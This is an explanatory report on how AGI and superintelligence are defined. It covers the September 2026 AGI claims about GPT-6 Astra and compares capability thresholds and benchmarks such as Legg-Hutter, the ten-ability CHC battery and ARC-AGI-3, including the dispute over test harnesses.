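# Definitions of AGI and Superintelligence: Capability Thresholds and Their Economic Value

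## What the two terms mean and what makes up a threshold

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) means a system far better than humans across virtually all such tasks. Both terms mark thresholds, but people disagree about which tasks count, which humans a system has to match and by how much it has to beat them. This disagreement mattered little while no machine came near any version of either threshold. In September 2026, two of the industry's best-known executives announced that AGI had arrived, and without an agreed definition it was hard to tell exactly what they were claiming.

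### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was even less definite before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "blurry", recalled an early expectation of a single moment that everyone would agree on, and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, summarized the message as "yes-ish".

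On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Nvidia has an obvious stake in the claim. According to Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, with 400,000 more to come. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived* (2026) noted that Huang had made such a declaration before, and it interpreted both as sales pitches.

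Observers outside the chip industry also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, he predicted that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The consultancy Forrester accepted that AGI had arrived, but its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* sets the bar for "competent AGI" at a system that works effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, carries out connected tasks over days and notices gaps in its own knowledge. Walsh and Forrester could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they use different thresholds.

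A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a scholarly association, tried to check the claims. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Society therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed, from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, to recent test batteries for AI agents. OpenAI reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the non-profit ARC Prize measured 62.7% or 99.9% on its puzzle environments, depending on the software around the model, and cautioned that even a perfect score there would not prove AGI.

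The AGI Society concluded that these results are evidence on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, and that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on others. For the imitation game, it had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. The Society also declined to credit Astra with everything OpenAI can do, arguing that when abilities are spread over several systems, they do not all belong to the one labelled AGI. For example, within days of the claims, OpenAI put forward a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had then formalised and verified it.

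One test on its list does have a pass mark. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus cited these criteria in his reply to Huang.

### Where the words came from

Superintelligence is the older of the two ideas. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Early descriptions of human-level AI referred to more everyday tasks. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a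 joke and have a fight, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take a human's place in essentially any industrial or military operation. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* dates the term to that year, though few people noticed it at the time. The term caught on after the early 2000s, when the researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a collection of essays and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested it. "General" distinguished it from the narrow AI of the day, programs that each did one thing, such as reading postcodes or filtering spam.

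The resulting book, edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, described AGI as a program that solves a variety of problems in a variety of domains and controls itself, with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. That definition includes no comparison with human performance. Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that he still regards the human level as "an arbitrary point". The early AGI researchers expected machines to surpass it.

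The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "superintelligence." In 1998 he defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it slightly differently, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This later definition doesn't mention the best brains, so readers have to decide which humans to use for the comparison.

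Recent usage has blurred the distinction between the two terms. In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains that many people who now speak of AGI really mean ASI, or else consciousness. On this view, generality and level of ability are separate dimensions, so a system can be superhuman but narrow, like a pocket calculator, or general but barely articulate, like the first large language models.

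### The parts of a threshold

A definition that a system can definitely meet or miss has to settle six things. Most published definitions leave some of them blank.

A threshold first specifies a set of tasks and the share of them that the system must manage. The "coffee test", often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. That takes a body, so a definition limited to cognitive tasks excludes it. The comparison group is the set of humans the system is measured against. On a question about tax, the median adult and the median tax lawyer set very different bars. The required margin is whether the system must equal those people or beat them, and by how much. A chess program has matched human play if it draws with the world champion, and exceeded it if it never loses to the champion.

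Reliability is how often the system succeeds without human intervention. A program that drafts a sound contract nine times in ten is useful to a lawyer who reads every draft, but dangerous for a client who has no lawyer. Autonomy concerns how much direction the system may receive. Running a company's accounts department for a month requires more autonomy than answering a well-posed question about its accounts. Cost also matters, since a machine that translates perfectly but costs $10,000 a page will not replace a translator.

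The parts fit together in one condition. Write *s* for the quality of the system's result on a task and *h* for the quality that the comparison group typically reaches. Let *m* be the required margin and *r* the required success rate. The system meets the definition if

P(*s* ≥ *h* + *m*) ≥ *r*

on at least a share *q* of the tasks in the set, with no more help than the definition allows and at no more than the stated cost.

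Under one possible definition, a system is AGI if it can do at least 90 out of 100 kinds of desk work as well as the median adult, in four attempts out of five, with a person on hand to answer questions and no limit on cost. An invented system called Quill can do 93 of the 100 under these conditions, so it counts as AGI. The table changes one requirement at a time while Quill stays the same.

| Part changed | New requirement | Quill's result | Verdict |
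|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | Add 20 tasks that involve learning a new job over several weeks | Manages 2 of the 20, so 95 of 120 (79%) | Not AGI |
| Comparison group | Median professional in each line of work | 58 of 100 | Not AGI |
| Margin | Half as many errors as the median adult | 70 of 100 | Not AGI |
| Reliability | 99 attempts in 100 | 41 of 100 | Not AGI |
| Autonomy | A week's work with nobody to ask | 12 of 100 | Not AGI |
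| Cost | No dearer than a human worker | $90 a task against $60 | Not AGI |

Wording also affects real forecasts. In surveys from the years before 2026, AI experts gave even odds that unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and that human *labour* would be fully automated by 2116. Both dates now look outdated, but they are 69 years apart even though the two questions differ mostly in wording.

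Whether an AI meets a threshold also depends on what counts as the system. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considered a definition under which an employer would prefer the AI to a human for almost any job, and judged early in 2026 that no model met it. People who say AGI already exists often reply that models have the raw intelligence and lack only the right scaffolding, the surrounding software that turns a model into an agent. Todd answers that some of the gaps seem to be in raw skill, and that scaffolding nobody has built yet cannot count towards a claim that AGI exists today.

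### Jagged abilities and the case against the word

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* that a system can satisfy one definition years before it satisfies the next, because AI has a jagged profile, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. If a machine instead went from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee to that of a person in everything at once, it would cross all the proposed thresholds at about the same time, and the distinctions between them would matter little.

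Toner calls the term a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts. It was precise enough in the 2000s, when people used "AGI" to refer to machines quite unlike the spam filters they had. Present systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so a speaker can no longer assume that a listener has a similar concept in mind. Toner lists serious claims, made in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, that AGI had arrived, at a time when other serious people put it a decade or more away. The September claims fit this pattern of disagreement.

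Astra's scores also look jagged, with 97.6% on one benchmark and 41.4% on another. The model may be uneven, or the second benchmark may be harder for everybody. Only a human score on the same tasks can show whether a result is above or below human level.

Toner wants people to name the event they have in mind. Somebody who expects the world to change "after AGI" might mean fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a human worker, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, or AI with moral status. These would have different consequences and could come years apart. She thinks "superintelligence" still works for the simpler idea that AI can become much more capable, because superintelligence is still distant. A commentator on the forum LessWrong, under the heading *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, objected that in some domains it is not so distant. If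 machines become far better than any human at proving theorems but remain mediocre elsewhere, "superintelligence" will stop referring to one clear thing, as "AGI" has.

AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that even an agreed threshold would not matter, because AI's properties and effects do not change abruptly at any such threshold. On this view, a better definition is wasted effort, since a company's declaration of AGI gives businesses, policymakers and safety researchers nothing to act on.

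### The case for keeping it

Toner concedes that love and justice are fuzzy concepts too, and nobody proposes to drop them. A vague word is useful as long as it points listeners in roughly the right direction, and she grants that "AGI" did this while the machines it described were far off. Todd says definitions are for picking out important concepts, so someone may call Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, an AGI if the label highlights something worth noticing about it.

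Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word of a text requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and a model that has mastered it can attempt an open-ended range of requests. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser. This definition uses "general" in its original sense, as the opposite of "narrow", and does not compare AI with humans. Its drawback is that it makes AGI a past event of moderate interest. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the early AGI community, does not accept that language models are AGI, because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet in order to learn.

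The best argument for keeping the term, to my mind's eye of the debate, turns on the difference between talking and deciding.

People can coordinate or speculate using a vague term, but a court, a regulator or a party to a contract needs a precise one, because each has to give a yes-or-no answer on whether the term applies.

### What a usable definition has to state

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, takes up the deciding. The paper treats a definition of AGI as a piece of equipment and asks whether independent, competent people could use it to reach a verdict when some of the parties stand to profit from one answer. It grades definitions low, partial or high on five criteria:

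- Testability: the definition supplies a procedure that others can repeat and that a system could fail.
- Generality: it demands breadth across quite different domains, through a list that nobody can quietly alter after seeing the results or through tasks the system was not prepared for.
- Autonomy: it states whether answering prompts is enough. Either answer is acceptable, and silence earns a low grade.
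- Comparison: it says which humans, or what other standard, the system has to match.
- Stability: the same rule gives comparable results over time, and changes apply only to future cases.

Reliability has no criterion of its own here, and cost comes in only as a detail of the comparison.

| Definition of AGI by | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
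| Better-than-human task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacement of paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on a grid of breadth and depth (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| An educated adult's full cognitive profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency at learning new tasks (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

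No definition gets a high grade for stability. Aguilera Briones then tests a common argument, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This claim can hold under a definition by task performance, provided everyone accepts the choice of tasks. It fails under a definition by cognitive profile, which requires a system to match the same adult in every domain, because the models that researchers tested in 2025 had severe deficits in storing long-term memories.

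The grades deserve some caution. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, devised the scale and did all the scoring, and nobody has checked whether a second rater would agree. The paper assembled the task-performance definition, which scores worst, from common phrases, so its low marks partly reflect the paper's vague wording. The evidence about models dates from 2024 and 2025 and includes weak puzzle scores that Astra has since surpassed. None of this affects the conflict over the educated adult, which follows from the two rules regardless of what the models can do.

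Alongside the grades, the paper includes an audit of power, which covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can appeal and who may change the rule. An interest in the verdict does not make a definition false, but OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft shows why these questions matter. Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI itself was responsible for the initial determination of AGI, and commercial rights depended on the result. In October 2025 the companies added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration. In April 2026 they set terms for the remaining payments that no longer depend on technological milestones. So a declaration of AGI once carried business consequences, contrary to *AGI is not a milestone*, though the two companies most affected later chose to reduce them.

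Brockman's and Huang's statements fail at testability, since Astra could not have failed a test that neither of them named.

### Two claims about what matters

Some people would move the debate away from the AGI line altogether because they think superhuman capability matters more than generality. They claim that a system far better than the best humans at a few important things would change more than one that equals an ordinary adult at everything. A threshold based on this view would give more weight to the margin over human performance and less to the task set.

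A bolder claim is that a system able to reliably do original scientific research at the level of the best human scientists would be valuable at any price. This removes the cost limit for one kind of task, and makes a great deal depend on what "reliably" means.

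## Definitions by breadth: how generality is specified and scored

Anyone who ranks superhuman ability above generality needs a way to measure generality. The AGI Society reports that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, and the best-developed candidates measure different things. One is a weighted sum over every task a computer could simulate, another is a battery of tests designed for people, and a third, ARC-AGI, tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar puzzles and games from very little experience. Each requires someone to decide how far excellence at one thing can make up for failure at another.

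### A sum over every computable task

In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence, in words that Todd quotes, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made the range as wide as mathematics allows. Their score for an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), with the sum running over every *μ* in *E*.

Here the agent *π* can be anything that chooses actions. An environment *μ* is a world with a rule for handing out rewards, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the score Υ is a kind of average over all environments in *E*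 that gives simpler ones more weight.

Suppose a five-bit program can simulate a game in which one button always gives a reward, and a crude model of a street market needs 25 bits. (Real environments need far longer programs.) Perfect play adds 1/32 to an agent's score in the button game, but only about 1/34,000,000 in the market. Complex environments still matter collectively because there are so many of them.

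Nobody can compute this score. The set *E* is infinite, and even a single weight cannot be computed in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those keep running, and no general method can tell which will eventually produce the right output.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper with Legg and Hutter among its fourteen authors, uses this incomputable score to describe intelligence as a continuum. It places AGI at roughly the median human and superintelligence far above, without setting an exact cut-off for either or scoring any system. At the top of the continuum is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, gives simpler hypotheses more credence, updates that credence as observations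 arrive, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. A specialist could beat AIXI in a particular environment, but no agent can beat it on the weighted sum. AIXI is also incomputable. Programs can approximate it, and the approximations improve with more computing power, although brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts for steady gains.

One weakness of the measure is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs it. Theorists usually dismiss this problem because one universal machine can imitate another with an interpreter of fixed length. But a 100-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, so two reference machines could rank the same two agents differently. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

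The other problem is that most computable worlds interest nobody. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the sum to tasks of current and future human interest. A hard restriction would void many of AIXI's guarantees, and somebody would have to decide what interests humans. The AGI Society's list of proposed tests includes a more practical test related to the measure, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which uses automatically generated environments and can accommodate agents of very different speeds.

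### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Because humans are the one general intelligence that everybody accepts, the paper bases its list of tasks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition. Psychologists built the theory from over a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory places a general factor at the top, broad abilities below that, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now use this structure.

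The definition uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Judge whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
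| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of somebody met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Trace the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
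| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These tasks come from a list of descriptions with examples rather than a fixed exam. Anyone can test a model on them by hand and add the best benchmarks available at the time. That makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers, but two graders can reach different totals, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They leave out physical skills, and their examples are all in English. Their "well-educated adult" standard is also more demanding than the phrase suggests, since a score of 100% requires mastery of everything on the list, which a college degree does not guarantee.

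GPT-5 lost 43 points, ten of them on long-term memory storage because it retained nothing between sessions. It lost seven on speed, where it read, wrote and did arithmetic quickly but earned nothing for tasks such as reacting to an image or moving a pointer. Working memory, retrieval and vision accounted for six each, and four of the six in retrieval were for invented facts. GPT-5 lost four points on hearing, where it got full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm or musical judgement. It also lost three on reasoning and one on general knowledge.

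Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can disguise such gaps. A model without long-term memory can reread a huge transcript for each answer, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. They call these workarounds "capability contortions". Rereading the transcript takes a lot of computation, and in their view it fails on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

The 57% score is for a model from 2025. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Early in 2026, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 running in agent software would score higher, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. He also suspected that even a score of 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some abilities that models lack are hard to test.

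### What an average hides

A single total doesn't show how a system's scores vary across abilities. A system that scores 80 on all ten abilities and one that scores 100 on eight and 0 on two both average 80, but the first system's lowest score is 80 and the second's is 0.

Average and minimum are the ends of a range of possible rules. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, writes them as one family, the power means:

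*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores and *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average at *p* = 1, the geometric mean at *p* = 0 (for ten abilities, the tenth root of the product of the scores), and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum score. The last column of the table shows the jagged system after its scores on the two missing abilities rise from 0 to 1.

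| Rule | Ten at 80 | Eight at 100, two at 0 | Eight at 100, two at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (*p* = 1) | 80 | 80 | 80.2 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 80 | 64 | 67 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 80 | 0 | 5 |
| Minimum | 80 | 0 | 1 |

With a pass mark of 75, both of the original systems pass by the average, but only the even one passes by any other rule in the table. Whether the jagged system should pass depends on how the abilities combine in use. If users can choose which jobs to give it, they can use it for the eight things it does superbly, and the average is a reasonable guide to how much it will help. If a job needs all ten abilities, the jagged system will fail because it scores zero on two of them. For example, a system that forgets each day's work overnight can't run a month-long project, however good it is at mathematics.

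The minimum does not reflect progress on any ability except the worst. The geometric mean can be too sensitive to small improvements. In the table, it jumps from 0 to 40 after one that no user would notice.

Fourati's preferred score is the average of *M*(*p*) as *p* runs from −1 to 1. On this score GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. GPT-5's ordinary average is 58% in Fourati's calculation, one point above the original. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but a true geometric mean would be 0 because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on that number. One a million times smaller would give about 4%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support,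 because percentages on the two tests aren't on a common scale.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on memory storage, which they say would suffer from a form of amnesia. Each of the ten abilities is worth at most 10 points, so a system can reach their AGI threshold of 100% only with full marks on all ten. At that threshold, using the average score or the minimum gives the same result. The choice between them does matter for judging how far GPT-5 is from AGI, and it would matter a great deal to anyone who proposed to declare AGI at 90%.

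### Intelligence as learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A program that plays Go superbly after millions of practice games is skilled, but on this account a person who learns an unfamiliar game in ten minutes may have shown more intelligence.

Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle, and about five minutes for the harder ones in ARC-AGI-2 (2025). Every puzzle is different, to prevent memorization. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), this protection weakened once developers could generate and train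 on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the Foundation noticed that the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own number codes for colours, though the prompt hadn't mentioned them.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use at most five keys, an undo button and a click. Without instructions, the player has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers excluded language, numbers and cultural symbols so players can rely only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition.

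An AI's score for a level is (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the number of moves people need and *a* is the number the AI needs, with a cap slightly above the human level. If people need 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. Oddly, an AI that matches people on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth scores 67% for the game, while one that finishes all five in twice as many moves as people scores 25%.

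By saying that humans can solve 100% of the games, the Foundation means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. The baseline *h* comes from the middle of the group that finished a level, so it leaves out those who gave up. An average person therefore scores well below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester got 48% on the public games.

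Scores rose very quickly. In March 2026 the best model on the private games, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported no higher score, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43%. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that shows the model each frame of the game and passes its chosen move back. It scored 99.9% with a different harness.

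In one run with the second harness, ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra invented a compact shorthand to note where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people even after they could finish the games.

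The measure counts only moves, not thinking time or money spent. Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098, or roughly $475 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Which of Astra's scores should count

The two harnesses gave Astra different kinds of memory. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the model developer's own memory features. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and summarize the conversation when it gets long.

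ARC Prize originally excluded harnesses from its official results because people can build their own understanding of the games into the software, so that the score measures their intelligence and not the model's. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of this, using a harness that researchers built after studying three of the public games. With the harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Nvidia has since built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

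This objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, which contains no advice about the games. OpenAI had argued for such settings in July, before Astra's release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn with only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest part disappeared too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it uses the same settings in its own products, and any customer can turn them on.

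Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including with reasoning off. With the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning off, 17.5% with a little reasoning, and 62.7% at the maximum. Astra may have scored higher with reasoning off than with a little reasoning because the standard harness discards the model's private reasoning, which matters less when there is none.

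TNW is harsher, concluding that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system rather than the model OpenAI is selling. ARC Prize still publishes both results and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

Astra's 99.9% is the better measure of whether a system can learn an unfamiliar skill as efficiently as a person, which is Chollet's definition, because the human testers could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. A test that erases a model's reasoning after every move mostly measures how well the model takes notes. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. The comparison that circulated most widely at the launch, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, is misleading because it mixes scores from two harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and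 Sol scored 7.8%.

The choice matters less than the headlines suggest. If the average tester gets 48% on the public games, an average person probably does no better on the harder private ones, where Astra got 62.7% even with the handicap. Neither score shows whether Astra had practised on similar games in training, as the Foundation suspects earlier models did for earlier tests. The adapter preserves memory within a game, but that gives no evidence of learning that lasts for weeks, on which GPT-5 scored zero in the human battery. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

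### Is generality only relative?

All these measures depend on which tasks someone selects. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this dependence is unavoidable and invalidates any absolute claim of AGI. Majumdar defines AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, the probability of encountering each task, a performance measure and a budget. An agent must succeed on a large enough share of tasks and meet eight further requirements, such as robustness and good use of tools. Under this definition, the claim "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false without the task probabilities.

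The first proof applies to any agent that performs better on some tasks than on others. If one world contains only a task the agent does better, another contains only a task it does worse, and the pass mark lies between its two scores, then the agent is AGI in the first world but not in the second. The proof is valid, but its worlds are absurd because a single task is not a wide range of tasks.

A second theorem concerns more realistic changes to the mix of tasks. Majumdar describes it as showing that arbitrarily small changes can make an agent stop qualifying as AGI, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If an agent may fail on 5% of tasks and actually fails on 1%, it would lose its status only after a little over 4% of the mix was replaced with tasks it can't do. A tiny change can disqualify only an agent that is already at the limit.

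Majumdar also proves that no program can inspect an agent's code and always decide correctly whether the agent is AGI. By the same theorem, no program can always decide whether another program sorts lists correctly, but programmers still test particular sorting programs and prove some of them correct.

These criticisms do not change the main point that generality, including human generality, depends on the mix of tasks. But generality can still be defined precisely once that mix is specified, just as a car's fuel consumption can be measured on a standard route. Legg and Hutter weight tasks by simplicity, Hendrycks and colleagues choose them using a theory of human abilities, and ARC-AGI-3 uses games that the test-taker has never seen. Majumdar cites a well-known result that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. This result does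 not apply to the Legg-Hutter formula, which weights problems unequally, but those weights depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine.

The best reply to Majumdar is another of his theorems, which shows that an agent's average under the least favourable mix of tasks equals its score on its worst task. An agent whose worst score is above the pass mark therefore passes under every mix. In the ten-ability example, the even system averages 80 under any weighting. The jagged system averages 80 with equal weights, 50 if half the weight falls on its two missing abilities, and 0 if all of it does. So the relativity of generality comes from uneven abilities, and it shrinks as the weakest ones improve.

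The scores of present systems still depend heavily on how the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 could score anywhere from 0%, with all the weight on memory storage, to 100%, with all of it on mathematics.

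## Definitions by performance level: from the median adult to organisations of experts

Whether a system reaches a threshold depends on the people it has to match as well as on the mix of tasks. The hypothetical system Quill stopped counting as AGI when the comparison group changed from median adults to median professionals. The least demanding published definitions compare an AI with an ordinary adult, and the most demanding compare it with all eight billion humans working together.

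### The Levels of AGI grid

The best-known scale is Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a grid, with rows for performance and columns for breadth. The columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
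|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculators, compilers | Human crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
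| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None; this would be superintelligence |

From level 2 up, the comparison covers only adults who have the relevant skill. A program that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. The restriction matters most for rare skills. Few adults can write code, so without the restriction, a program that produced ten working lines would beat the median adult and still be useless to a software company.

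A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so excellent results on a few tasks don't raise it. In 2023, language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did worse at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, also at DeepMind, described current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI.

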